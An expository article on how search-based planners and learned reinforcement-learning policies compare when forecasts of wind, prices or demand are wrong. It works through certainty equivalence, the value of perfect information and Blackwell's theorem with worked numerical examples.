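# Planners and learned policies when forecasts are wrong

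## Planners, learned policies and forecasts: what is being compared

A planner is a program that uses a model of its surroundings to compare possible sequences of actions, then picks the sequence with the best predicted result. A learned policy is a rule, produced by training, that goes directly from the present situation to an action. Engineers use both to run batteries, steer robots and keep balloons in place. In all of these jobs, the result depends partly on something outside the program's control, such as the weather or the price of electricity, and a planner needs some forecast of it. These forecasts are often wrong. A common view is that planners do very well with a good forecast and badly with a poor one, while the performance of learned policies varies less.

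### A balloon in a changing wind

A high-altitude balloon with no propeller can only rise, sink or hold its altitude. Winds at different altitudes often blow in different directions, so a controller can move the balloon sideways by changing its altitude. Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, and Schuler, Kiselev and colleagues (2025), in *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, both built controllers to keep such a balloon within 50 km of a ground station and scored them by the share of time it spent within that range.

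The balloon has all the parts of what Powell (2019), in *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control*, calls a sequential decision problem. The *state* is the information that one needs at a given moment to work out costs and what can happen next: the balloon's position and altitude, the charge in its battery, the wind around it. The *action* is whatever the controller can choose, here up, down or stay. The *exogenous process* is the part of the environment that changes regardless of what the balloon does, which is the wind. A transition function ties these together:

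$$S_{t+1} = S^M(S_t, x_t, W_{t+1})$$

Here $S_t$ is the state at time $t$, $x_t$ is the action, and $W_{t+1}$ is the new value of the exogenous process, which arrives between $t$ and $t+1$. The index on $W$ is where the difficulty lies, because the controller has to choose $x_t$ before the next wind has blown. (The word "exogenous" fits wind better than it fits prices. As Powell notes, someone who sells enough shares can push the price down.)

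A *forecast* is an estimate of values of the exogenous process that the controller cannot yet observe, and the *forecast error* is the difference between the forecast and actual values. For balloons, Schuler and colleagues report that the real wind at a given altitude sometimes blows in exactly the opposite direction to the forecast wind.

### Search and training

In the technical literature, a *policy* is any rule that turns a state into an action, so a planner is a policy too. People who compare "planners" with "policies" usually use "policy" more narrowly, to mean a rule that doesn't search when choosing an action.

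A *search-based planner* searches for a plan when it has to choose an action. For the balloon, it might simulate an hour of climbing followed by five hours of drifting, score the resulting path, try other sequences, and keep the best one. The number of steps the plan covers is the *planning horizon*. Few planners carry out the whole plan. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) describes the standard scheme, which is to optimise over several steps, apply the first action, discard the rest, and repeat from the new state. This is *receding-horizon control*, also called model predictive control or MPC. Some versions carry out more than one action before replanning. The balloon planner of Pasetsky and colleagues, for instance, plans twelve hours and carries out the first 72 minutes.

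*Reinforcement learning* does most of its computation before the policy is used. A program acts, usually in a simulator, and collects a numerical reward for good results, while a training algorithm adjusts the program's parameters to raise the total reward. In *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) describe the trained program, or policy, as an explicit function of the state that needs no optimisation at run time. This makes the policy fast, but they also point out that training usually takes place inside a model. For example, a balloon policy trained on thousands of simulated winds has parameters that reflect how those winds tend to change, even if it never receives a forecast.

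Many real systems mix the two methods. Bertsekas's main example is AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, which searches many moves ahead and uses a trained network to score the positions it reaches. The training also produced a player that could pick moves instantly, but it was too inaccurate to use directly.

### A true future and an assumed one

Two planners can run identical code and still be very different things, depending on what goes into them.

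A *perfect-information planner* is given the true future of the exogenous process, which for the balloon means tomorrow's actual winds. Nobody can deploy such a planner, but it is a useful benchmark. Researchers often report *regret*, which is how much worse a decision rule does than the best plan chosen with full knowledge of the future. In *Optimal navigation in two-dimensional flows*, Parfenyev (2025) used a similar benchmark for a problem first posed by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, that of finding the quickest route for a craft of fixed speed through a known current. Compared with routes computed with the whole flow known in advance, learned policies took 3–10% longer in regular flows and 35–75% longer in turbulence that changed over time.

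A *certainty-equivalent planner* has only a forecast and optimises as if it were exactly true. *Directed Time Series Regression for Control* (2012) defines this for receding-horizon control as assuming that future disturbances will follow the single sequence a forecasting model has produced. In the balloon example, the planner computes the best route through tomorrow's forecast winds. If the forecast is exact, the perfect-information planner would choose the same route. If the forecast is wrong, the route is still the best one for the forecast winds but may not be the best one for the actual winds.

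Planning as if forecasts were certain, known as certainty equivalence, can work well. *Directed Time Series Regression for Control* notes that for linear systems with quadratic costs, a certainty-equivalent planner comes arbitrarily close to the best possible performance as its horizon grows, if each forecast equals the true expected value. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses certainty equivalence as the baseline throughout its chapter on reinforcement learning and reports that it is hard to beat.

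A controller with perfect information can still plan imperfectly. *Qualified Educational Capacity Planning under Heterogeneous Student Support Needs* (2026), a simulated staffing problem for schools, ran one receding-horizon controller with and without advance knowledge of surprise events. When a new category of student need appeared without warning, the average cost was 419 for the ordinary controller and 339 for the one with foresight. When the new category was announced beforehand, the costs were 335 and 339, so the ordinary controller did very slightly better. The comparison measures how much foresight helps that particular controller, and a better optimiser might beat both versions.

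### Method and information

Systems compared as "planner against policy" can differ in both method and information. The method is either online search or a trained policy, and the information is either a forecast or current observations only. All four combinations exist.

Search with a forecast is the familiar case. One version of the planner of Pasetsky and colleagues, for example, searches through the full wind forecast. A planner without a forecast still has to assume something about the future, and the simplest assumption is that nothing will change. *Gym-ANM* (2021), a set of simulated electricity networks for testing controllers, includes a receding-horizon controller that holds present demand and generation limits constant over the horizon. It also includes the same controller with a perfect forecast, so the two differ only in their information about the future.

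The learned policy of Schuler and colleagues takes as input a column of winds from a weather dataset, which stands in for the forecast, while a different set of synthetic winds moves the balloon. The policy is therefore trained with forecast errors throughout. An *observation-only policy* receives no forecast. Iceland, Tuisov and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards*, trained one to cross a field of rotating sprinklers without getting wet. At each step it receives two images of the present scene, at different scales, and it has no memory of earlier images.

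| | Forecast as input | Current observations only |
|---|---|---|
| **Online search** | Balloon planner that searches through the wind forecast (Pasetsky and colleagues) | Grid controller that assumes present conditions will continue (*Gym-ANM*) |
| **Trained policy** | Balloon policy that takes in a column of forecast winds (Schuler and colleagues) | Sprinkler-avoiding policy that takes in images of the present scene (Iceland and colleagues) |

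The table's columns are less clearly defined than its rows. In the balloon work, for example, a "forecast" is often an estimate of the current wind at altitudes other than the balloon's, and some controllers correct it with the balloon's own measurements.

A claim that a planner beat a policy can be about the method or about the information each one had. Pasetsky and colleagues compared methods by giving their planner and a trained policy the same wind column. The planner kept the balloon in the circle 39.4% of the time and the policy 31.8%. They also tested the effect of information by keeping the planner and changing its wind data.

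In the sprinkler experiment, the planner and the policy differed in both method and information, so it is harder to tell which caused the gap in their results. Iceland and colleagues had every sprinkler turn at a constant 10 degrees per second and gave their future positions to A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A\* reached the goal in all 1,000 runs. The trained policy, with only the present scene as input, reached it in 85.3%. One could argue that the gap of almost 15 points is mostly due to method. Because all the sprinklers turned at the same constant speed, their future positions could in principle be worked out from the present scene, and the policy could have learned to do this in training. But the experiment was not designed to test this, which would require a planner without the future positions or a policy with them.

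### Degradation curves and the crossover point

So far the forecast has been either perfect or absent, but real forecasts are somewhere in between. A natural way to study them is to vary the size of the forecast error and plot performance against it. This plot is called a *degradation curve*.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead* (2026) shows how to build one, using a battery that buys and stores energy. The forecast price is the true price with random noise on top:

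$$\hat{p}_u = p_u(1 + \sigma\varepsilon_u)$$

Here $p_u$ is the true price at time $u$, $\varepsilon_u$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets the noise level, from 0 (a perfect forecast) to 1. If the true price is 50, the draw is 0.8 and $\sigma$ is 0.2, the forecast is 58. Demand forecasts are generated the same way. Every method gets the same random draws, so none benefits from luckier errors.

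At $\sigma = 0$, a certainty-equivalent planner is a perfect-information planner, so its curve starts at perfect-information performance. An observation-only policy's curve is flat because the policy doesn't receive forecasts. The *crossover point* is the forecast error at which the two perform equally well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner keeps a balloon in its circle 60% of the time with an exact forecast and loses 10 percentage points for each unit of error, while an observation-only policy does so 40% of the time at every error level. The crossover point is then two units. If the policy instead achieved 50%, the crossover point would be one unit, with the same planner. A crossover point therefore depends on both controllers and the task, so it is limited evidence about planning in general.

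Learned policies that do take a forecast do not always perform much worse as its errors grow. *Safe Receding Horizon Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control for Degradation-Aware Battery Dispatch* (2026) added noise to the solar and demand forecasts of a trained battery controller, and its regret increased by only 3.75% as the noise rose from zero to 30%. The controller reads the battery's true charge at every step, and errors that average zero partly cancel out. Errors in the same direction for hours would be a harder test.

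The comparison also depends on how an experimenter produces the error. An experimenter can corrupt the forecast and leave the world unchanged, as in the price example, or keep the forecast and make the world deviate further from it. Pasetsky and colleagues used the second method with wind and found that the two controllers' performance crossed over at about three times the normal noise. Larger wind deviations also change the task itself, so even an observation-only policy may do better or worse, and its performance is no longer guaranteed to stay constant. For this reason, they reported only the difference between the two controllers at each noise level.

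The usual claim is that the planner's curve starts higher and falls faster. Schuler and colleagues chose reinforcement learning over a more deterministic controller partly because real winds often differ so much from forecasts. *Optimal control of point-to-point navigation in turbulent time-dependent flows using Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argued that learning is the way to overcome the instability of optimal routes in chaotic flows. When Iceland and colleagues let the sprinklers' speeds vary at random, the planner's lead disappeared. With one second of computing per decision, it succeeded in 75.6% of runs, against 76.3% for the trained policy.

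These results don't quite establish the claim. The difference between 75.6% and 76.3% is too small to favor either side, since with 1,000 runs each figure has a sampling error of more than one percentage point. More importantly, Iceland and colleagues replaced A\* in the random setting with UCT, a tree search that samples many possible futures, because A\* would have needed a single fixed prediction. So they never measured what happens to a planner that treats a wrong forecast as true. They did find that UCT depends heavily on computing time. With two milliseconds per decision, roughly what the policy needed, it succeeded in only 3.9% of runs.

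In Parfenyev's results, the learned policies fell further behind the computed routes in turbulence, although the usual claim might lead one to expect them to catch up there. The computed routes were based on exact knowledge of the flow, so turbulence made the environment more difficult without making the forecast worse. Those routes were also fragile in the turbulent flows, where changing the starting direction by a fiftieth of a degree was enough to make the craft miss its target if it followed the route without correction.

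It is not yet clear whether planners lose their lead as forecasts get worse or, if they do, whether the cause is planning ahead, the forecast itself, or treating the forecast as certain.

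## How much a perfect forecast is worth

Decision theorists value a forecast by how much it improves the results of people's decisions. A forecast that never changes a decision is worth nothing, however accurate it is. No forecast can be worth more than a perfect one, whose value is called the *expected value of perfect information*. This is the average result for someone who learns the future before choosing, minus the average result of the best choice available without learning it.

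Suppose a driver chooses between two routes every morning. Route A always takes 10 minutes. Route B takes 4 minutes on clear days and 20 on congested days, and the two kinds of day are equally likely. Without a forecast, the driver takes A, because B averages 12 minutes. With a perfect forecast, the driver takes B on clear days and A on congested days, and the average falls from 10 minutes to 7. The expected value of perfect information is the difference, 3 minutes per day, which is the most that any traffic forecast could be worth to this driver.

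This value is never negative. Let $r(a,w)$ be the reward from action $a$ when the exogenous process takes the value $w$. For each $w$, the best action for that $w$ does at least as well as any fixed action $a$. Averaging over $w$ preserves this, and it holds for every fixed $a$, including the one that is best on average. So

$$\mathbb{E}_w\left[\max_a r(a,w)\right] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}_w\left[r(a,w)\right]$$

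The expected value of perfect information is the left side minus the right side. (With costs, the maximums become minimums and the inequality reverses.) The inequality holds because someone who knows the future can still do whatever they would have done without knowing it. The two sides are equal when a single action is best whatever happens. If B cost either 4 or 9, the driver would always take B, and a perfect forecast would be worthless. The inequality is a case of Jensen's inequality, and *Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Transition Predictions* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it at every step of a longer decision problem.

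### A forecast that is sometimes wrong

Now suppose that the forecast is right with probability $q$, on clear and congested days alike, and that the driver always obeys it. On half of all days the forecast is for clear roads. The driver then takes B and pays 4 with probability $q$ and 20 otherwise, which averages $20 - 16q$. On the other half, the driver takes A and pays 10. The average cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(20 - 16q) + \tfrac{1}{2}(10) = 15 - 8q$$

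This equals 7 when the forecast is perfect. At $q = 0.5$ the forecast is no better than a coin toss, and obeying it gives 11, which is 1 worse than ignoring it. Obeying helps only if $q$ is above 0.625. A forecast that is right 60% of the time is better than chance, but obeying it is still slightly worse than ignoring it, because taking B saves 6 on a clear day and loses 10 on a congested one.

A driver who knows $q$ can do better than this. If $q$ is between 0.375 and 0.625, the driver should take A every day. If $q$ is below 0.375, the forecast is wrong so often that the driver should do the opposite of what it suggests, at an average cost of $7 + 8q$.

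| Probability that the forecast is right | Average cost of obeying it | Average cost of using it as well as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 0.625 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 13.4 | 8.6 |
| 0 | 15 | 7 |

A forecast that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, provided the driver knows it is always wrong. The costs in the last column never exceed 10, the cost of having no forecast, but a driver can achieve them only by knowing how reliable the forecast is. A driver who believes that $q$ is 0.9 when it is really 0.55 will follow the forecast and expect a cost of 7.8, but the actual cost will be 10.6.

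### Plans made with hindsight

A researcher can also compute the perfect-information result from past records. In the example, they could take a year of traffic data, pick the lower-cost route for each day, and find an average cost of about 7. The best a driver could have done without a forecast was 10. The difference of 3 counts as regret, but better decision-making wouldn't have removed it.

Brown and Smith (2022) give the general argument in their review, *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*. Any real decision rule must satisfy *nonanticipativity*, which means that each action can depend only on what is known when it is taken. A perfect-information planner is free of this constraint. Dropping a constraint can only add to the available policies, so the best policy without it is at least as good as the best policy with it. No deployable policy can therefore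 beat the perfect-information result on average, but the argument doesn't show that any policy can get close to it.

Brown and Smith give an example in which knowing demand in advance saves a lot. A shop orders stock over five periods at a cost of 2 per unit. In every period but the last, it pays 1 for each unit left over and 9 for each unit it is short. Total demand over the five periods averages 124 units. If the shop knew demand in advance, it would order exactly what it needed and pay 248 on average. Without this knowledge, the best possible policy costs an average of 294 when demand follows a Poisson distribution and 607 when it follows a geometric distribution, which has the same averages but varies much more.

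The perfect-information cost is 248 in both cases, because it depends only on average demand. An optimal policy therefore has a regret of 359 in the geometric case, and someone who saw only that figure could easily think the policy was bad.

Balseiro and Brown (2019), in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality*, describe loose bounds as a general limitation of perfect-information analysis, since perfect information is quite valuable in many problems. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020), which uses such bounds in reinforcement learning, also notes that they can be quite loose. They can still be useful. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) builds them into a search-based planner and reports that even the simplest version may be quite effective in a ride-sharing problem.

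Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in an earlier paper also called *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, make the benchmark more realistic by letting the planner see the future but penalizing it for using what it sees. In the shop example, one such penalty replaces the actual cost of leftover or missing stock in each period with the cost the shop would have expected at the time. In the geometric case, this raises the benchmark from 248 to about 600, close to the true optimum of 607. In principle, there is always a penalty that raises the benchmark to the true optimum, but finding it requires knowing the value of the optimal policy, which would make the benchmark unnecessary.

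Comparing a real policy with a hindsight plan can also show where the policy goes wrong. Brown and Smith describe an inventory problem in which demand could fall without warning. The hindsight plan cut orders before each fall, which no real policy could do. But the comparison also showed that a simple ordering policy was buying too much because it ignored the chance of a fall, which suggested a better policy.

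The value of perfect information can also overstate how much a realistic forecast would help. In another version of the shop problem, the price of stock and the average level of demand both change randomly over time. With geometric demand, the best policy costs 644. Knowing all future prices and average demand levels, but not the actual demand, lowers this only to about 637. Knowing the actual demand as well lowers it to 300. Nearly all of the value of perfect information therefore comes from knowing how demand will vary around its average, which no forecaster could predict in this model.

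### Blackwell's theorem

A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell helps answer whether imperfect information can do harm. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) gave a general way to compare two sources of information, and his *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) extended the result to sources with infinitely many possible outcomes. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states the theorem in terms of signals, which include forecasts. One signal is at least as informative as another if every decision-maker who reasons correctly about probabilities can do at least as well with it on average, whatever the decision. This is true exactly when adding randomness to the more informative signal can produce the less informative one.

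In the route example, anyone with a forecast that is right 90% of the time can turn it into one that is right 70% of the time by reversing it on a random quarter of days. The 90% forecast is therefore at least as good for every decision. Reversing it on a random half of days turns it into a coin toss, which is equivalent to having no forecast. Anyone can likewise replace any other forecast with random noise, so an optimal decision-maker can't lose on average by receiving free extra information.

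This conclusion depends on several conditions:

- The decision-maker knows how often the forecast is wrong, and in what ways. The driver who believed in a 90% forecast did not.
- They combine the forecast correctly with what they already know, and then choose the action with the best average result.
- The forecast is free, including the time and computing power needed to use it.
- The forecast doesn't change what it predicts. If every driver in a city received the same forecast of clear roads on route B, they might all take B and congest it.

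The guarantee also applies only on average. A driver with an 80% forecast averages 8.6 instead of 10, but still ends up on a congested route B one day in ten.

Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank every pair of forecasts. Suppose one forecaster predicts a clear day on half of the clear days and never on a congested one, while another is right 80% of the time on both kinds of day. With route A at 10, the cautious forecaster is slightly more useful, with an average cost of 8.5 against 8.6. If route A cost 15 instead, the driver would take B every day whatever the cautious forecaster predicted, at an average cost of 12, while the other forecaster would bring the average down to 11.1. So the better forecast depends on the decision, and a single measure of forecast error can't always identify it.

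### What it means when a planner does worse

Blackwell's theorem implies that a planner can do at least as well on average as an observation-only policy if it receives everything the policy observes plus a forecast, because it can ignore the forecast and do what the policy would do. If the planner still does worse on average, either it is misusing the forecast, for example by treating it as exact, or it has the wrong model of the forecast's errors.

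The theorem applies to optimal decision-makers, so a planner can also fall behind because it has too little time to search, as the sprinkler planner did with two milliseconds per decision. The policy may also reflect information that the planner lacks. A driver who has learned from experience to take route A has in effect learned that B costs 12 on average, and a planner that treats each day's forecast as correct doesn't use that average. Searching through many plans can add to the problem, because the plan that looks best is often one that the forecast's errors favor, an effect known as the optimiser's curse.

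In *Skill-Constrained Model Predictive Control for Resilient Manufacturing Supply Chains*, Sanoja (2026) tested a receding-horizon controller that divides four workers' hours between production and training in a simulated factory. Sanoja describes the controller as certainty-equivalent. In one scenario, the factory announces a new product that none of the workers can make yet. With a forecast of the correct average demand, the controller's cost was 1,992. Random forecast errors with a standard deviation of 15% raised the cost to 3,002, and a forecast that was consistently 20% too low raised it to 5,189. A fixed plan that trained workers in advance and used no forecast had a cost of 2,108.

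Even with the correct forecast, the controller had only a small advantage over the fixed plan, with a lower cost in just 13 of 20 runs. When the forecast had random errors, the controller's cost was 894 higher than the fixed plan's. An optimal decision-maker with the same noisy forecast could have followed the fixed plan instead, so the noise alone doesn't explain the loss. However, Sanoja designed the fixed plans knowing which skills might become critical, so they included some information about the future even without a forecast.

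### Foresight on surprise and announced shocks

The school staffing simulation in *Qualified Educational Capacity Planning under Heterogeneous Student Support Needs* was designed partly to measure the value of foresight. Eight staff members divide their time between helping students and training for new kinds of work. Partway through, a new category of student need appears that none of them is yet qualified to handle. When this change would otherwise have come as a surprise, giving the ordinary controller perfect foresight lowered its average cost from 419 to 339.

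The paper describes this as a 24% cost reduction, but the saving is 19% of the ordinary controller's cost. The 24% figure comes from dividing the difference by the lower cost. Both figures are based on only eight simulated runs per scenario, in one small artificial school.

Foresight made almost no difference when the new need was announced, and it lowered the cost of an announced staff absence by only 2% (from 670 to 657). This is expected, because the announcement gave the ordinary controller the same information as the controller with foresight. The small differences come from the optimisation software, which stops once it finds a plan close enough to the best one.

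It is more informative to compare the ordinary controller's cost with an announcement, 335, to its cost without one, 419. A few periods' notice was enough because staff needed only one or two periods of training. Sanoja found something similar in the factory, where delaying the forecast by three shifts had no effect on cost in any of the 20 runs because a worker could learn the new skill within one shift.

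*Qualified Educational Capacity Planning* states that a controller with perfect foresight does not set an upper limit on how well other policies can perform, and calls it a "peer" of the ordinary controller. The perfect-foresight controller has better information, but it still plans only six periods ahead in a 40-period simulation and uses the same approximate optimiser. Brown and Smith's perfect-information bound applies to a planner that finds the best plan for the entire future.

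This distinction had a large effect when the researchers made training much slower, so that a new qualification took seven or eight periods. Neither controller could complete the training within its six-period horizon, so starting it had no benefit in either controller's calculations. With a disruption lasting 20 periods, both had an average cost of 3,570, so foresight was worth nothing. A fixed plan that trained a few staff members from the start, without information about when the new need would arise, cost 1,725. A planner that optimised over all 40 periods with perfect foresight could have chosen that plan, so its average cost would have been 1,725 or less.

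## What goes wrong when a noisy forecast is treated as true

Treating a single forecast as certain is sometimes right. The economist Herbert Simon proved this for one class of problems in 1956, and Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, showed it for the first action of a plan covering several periods. Theil credited the theorem to Simon and described his own work as a generalisation in a later paper for the *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*. The theorem has several premises, and a planner can go wrong when any of them fails.

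### When planning on the average is optimal

Suppose someone has to choose a number $a$ before learning the value of $w$, and then pays the square of the difference. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* (2024) give a short proof that the best choice depends only on the mean of $w$, written $\bar w$:

$$\mathbb{E}[(a-w)^2] = (a-\bar w)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(w)$$

The choice of $a$ affects only the first term, which is zero when $a = \bar w$. The variance remains because $w$ is unknown.

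The theorem extends this to a sequence of decisions. Let the state change according to $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$, where $u_t$ is the action and $w_t$ is a disturbance from the exogenous process. Let the cost be quadratic, so that it grows with the square of the state's distance from its target and the square of the effort used. If the whole future were known, the best action would be a linear function of the present state and the future disturbances, a form that Zhang, Li and Li (2021), in *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions*, use as their starting point:

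$$u_t = -Kx_t - K_0w_t - K_1w_{t+1} - \dots$$

The average of a linear function equals the function applied to the averages of its inputs. A planner that doesn't know the future can therefore act optimally by using each disturbance's *conditional mean* in this formula. The conditional mean is the average given everything the planner knows at the time.

Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, describe certainty equivalence as two steps: optimise as if the future were known, then substitute the best forecasts. More noise raises the loss but leaves the decision rule unchanged. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* confirms this numerically in a small control problem, where the best action is about −0.52 times the current deviation from the target whether the noise has a standard deviation of 0 or 3. The extra loss due to noise grows with the square of that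 standard deviation.

The planner still has to respond to what happens. In *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty*, Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024) distinguish certainty-equivalent control, which replans from each new state, from carrying out a fixed sequence of actions, which the theorem doesn't justify.

### What happens when the premises fail

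Noise that multiplies the action changes which action is best. Suppose a boat is a distance $x$ from its mooring, and its engine moves it $b$ times the distance the planner requests, where $b$ has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25. A certainty-equivalent planner assumes that $b$ is exactly 1 and requests the full distance, so its expected squared miss is $0.25x^2$. Requesting only 80% of the distance lowers this to $0.2x^2$, because a smaller request reduces the effect of the engine's error.

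Nguyen (2025), in *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control*, tested a receding-horizon controller on a simulated linear system and found a similar difference. When the errors affected only the forecast disturbances, regret grew more slowly than the run length at every noise level, so the average regret per step fell. When Nguyen added errors to all of the planner's data, including the numbers that describe how the system responds to actions, regret grew this slowly only if the errors were small and the planning horizon was long enough. These results come from one starting state and one set of true parameters.

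**Linear dynamics.** In a nonlinear system, it may be unclear what planning on the mean involves. *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory* (van de Water and Willems, 1981) gives the example of a random quantity $a$ that could equally be written as $b^2$. If $b$ is equally likely to be 1 or 3, its mean is 2, whose square is 4, but the mean of $a$ is 5. Two planners that both replace random quantities with their means could therefore use different models. The same problem arises with wind turbines. Their power grows roughly with the cube of the wind speed over much of their range, so a planner that calculates power from the mean wind speed will underestimate the mean power.

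When the cost is not quadratic, the spread of possible outcomes can matter as well as their mean. Hansen and Sargent mention household saving as a leading example. A household with quadratic preferences saves the same amount whether its future income is certain or risky, if the mean is the same. Under other common assumptions about preferences, it saves more when its income is risky, as a precaution.

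Planning on the mean can do badly even when the only goal is to minimize the average distance to a target. *Certainty equivalence* proves that this distance can be up to three times the best achievable average, and gives examples that come arbitrarily close to that limit. In one example, the target is at −1 on 99% of days and at 99 on the other 1%, so its mean is 0. The only available actions are −1 and +1. Both are equally close to the mean, so a planner that considers only the mean might choose +1, which has an average distance of 2.96, compared with 1 for −1.

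That example depends on a rare, extreme value. When costs and dynamics are smooth and the noise is small, planning on the mean is nearly optimal. Malinvaud (1969), in *First Order Certainty Equivalence*, proved an approximate version of the theorem for differentiable functions. Messerer and colleagues showed that if the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the certainty-equivalent action differs from the best action by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. The extra cost is of order $\sigma^4$, so halving small noise typically divides it by 16. A smooth cost curve is almost flat near its minimum, so a small error in the action raises the cost roughly in proportion to the square of the error.

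Their numerical example has ten decisions, each followed by a disturbance of either $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$, so they could compute the optimum over all 1,024 possible disturbance sequences. The controller also incurred a penalty if the state fell below −0.1. The certainty-equivalent and optimal costs were barely distinguishable when $\sigma$ was 0.05. When $\sigma$ was about 0.1, the fourth-power relationship broke down for some starting states because the −0.1 limit began to affect the results. They conclude that planners which account for uncertainty can do much better than certainty-equivalent ones only when disturbances are large or there are constraints.

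The theorem assumes that the planner has a correct model of its surroundings, apart from the random noise, and that its actions don't affect what it can learn. Hansen and Sargent also analyse a planner that allows for errors in its model. It still optimises as if the future were known, but it takes its forecasts from a deliberately pessimistic model, so the amount of noise affects its actions. Actions can also influence what a controller observes later, as van de Water and Willems point out. For example, a balloon that changes altitude can measure the wind at its new altitude. A planner that treats its wind forecast as certain assigns no value to that measurement.

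The number the planner treats as certain has to be the conditional mean, the forecast with the lowest mean squared error. A forecast can be unbiased, meaning its errors average zero, without being the conditional mean.

### A tracking example

Suppose a target moves along a line, and a controller has to choose a position $a_t$ before it sees the target's next position, $w_t$. The controller pays the squared distance between the two. The target's position has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and it changes according to

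$$w_t = 0.8\,w_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

where $\eta_t$ is a new random change, independent of the past, with variance 0.36. The correlation between one position and the next is therefore 0.8, and the variance stays at $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$.

An observation-only policy knows $w_{t-1}$. Its best choice is $0.8\,w_{t-1}$, which misses the target by $\eta_t$ and so costs 0.36 on average. (Going to the target's last position would cost slightly more, 0.40.)

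A certainty-equivalent planner also receives a forecast, $f_t = w_t + e_t$, where the error $e_t$ is independent of the target and has mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The planner treats the forecast as true and chooses $a_t = f_t$, so it misses the target by $e_t$ and its mean squared error is $s^2$. It does better than the observation-only policy when $s$ is below 0.6 and worse when $s$ is above 0.6.

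A controller can also use both sources of information. Suppose it puts weight $k$ on the forecast and $1-k$ on the observation-only estimate:

$$a_t = k f_t + (1-k)\,0.8\,w_{t-1}$$

It then misses by $k e_t - (1-k)\eta_t$. The two errors are independent, so the average cost is

$$k^2 s^2 + (1-k)^2\,0.36$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives the best weight, and putting this weight back into the formula gives the cost:

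$$k = \frac{0.36}{0.36+s^2}, \qquad \text{cost} = \frac{0.36\,s^2}{0.36+s^2}$$

This cost is lower than both $s^2$ and 0.36 whenever $s$ is above zero.

| Standard deviation of the forecast error | Cost of following the forecast | Cost of the observation-only policy | Best weight on the forecast | Cost of weighting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.072 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
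| 1 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.265 |

At the crossover point, giving the forecast a weight of one half would halve the cost, though someone comparing only the planner and the observation-only policy might wrongly conclude that the forecast had become useless. Even at $s = 1$, where the planner's cost is almost three times that of the observation-only policy, a controller that gives the forecast about a quarter of the weight still does better than one that ignores it.

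The certainty-equivalent planner overreacts to noisy forecasts. Suppose the target was last at 0, the forecast position is 2, and $s = 1$. The planner goes to 2, while the weighted rule goes to 0.53. A forecast that far from the target's last position is more likely to contain a large error than to reflect a large movement.

If the target's movements and the forecast errors are normally distributed, 0.53 is the conditional mean, so by the theorem a planner that treated 0.53 as certain would be optimal. The harm in this example comes from using the raw forecast as the estimate, not from planning ahead or planning on a single number.

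Treating the forecast as true adds little cost when $s$ is small. The extra cost over the weighted rule is $s^4/(0.36+s^2)$, which is 0.018 at $s = 0.3$ and 0.735 at $s = 1$. When errors are small, it grows with their fourth power, as in the result of Messerer and colleagues, and for the same reason. The planner's action differs from the best one by an amount of order $s^2$, and the extra cost is the square of that difference. Someone who has only tested a planner with good forecasts could easily overlook the problem.

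*Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studies the worst case over a whole sequence of decisions. It measures a controller by the ratio of its cost to the cost with perfect information. A planner that fully follows its predictions achieves a ratio of 1 when they are exact, but the ratio can grow without limit as the prediction errors grow. If the planner ignores the predictions, the ratio stays below a constant. The paper proposes a controller with an adjustable weight between these two extremes.

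As in the route example, the controller needs an accurate estimate of the forecast's reliability. A controller using $s = 0.3$ when the true value was 1 would have an average loss of about 0.65, which is worse than having no forecast.

### Two structures of forecast noise

The example assumed that the forecast equals the truth plus independent noise. This is a reasonable description of a *noisy reading*, such as a measurement from a cheap sensor. Many forecasts have the opposite structure, in which the truth equals the forecast plus noise:

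$$w_t = f_t + e_t$$

The error in a good statistical forecast is nearly independent of everything known when the forecast is issued, because the forecast includes what the forecaster can predict and leaves out the rest. Statisticians call this *Berkson* error, to distinguish it from the *classical* error in a noisy reading.

In both cases, the errors average zero and have variance $s^2$, but a planner should treat the two forecasts differently. A noisy reading varies more than the truth, with a variance of $1+s^2$ in the tracking example. Given only a reading of $f$, the target's expected position is $f/(1+s^2)$, or about $0.74f$ when $s = 0.6$. A forecast with the opposite structure varies less than the truth and is already the conditional mean of the position, so with quadratic costs the planner should follow it exactly.

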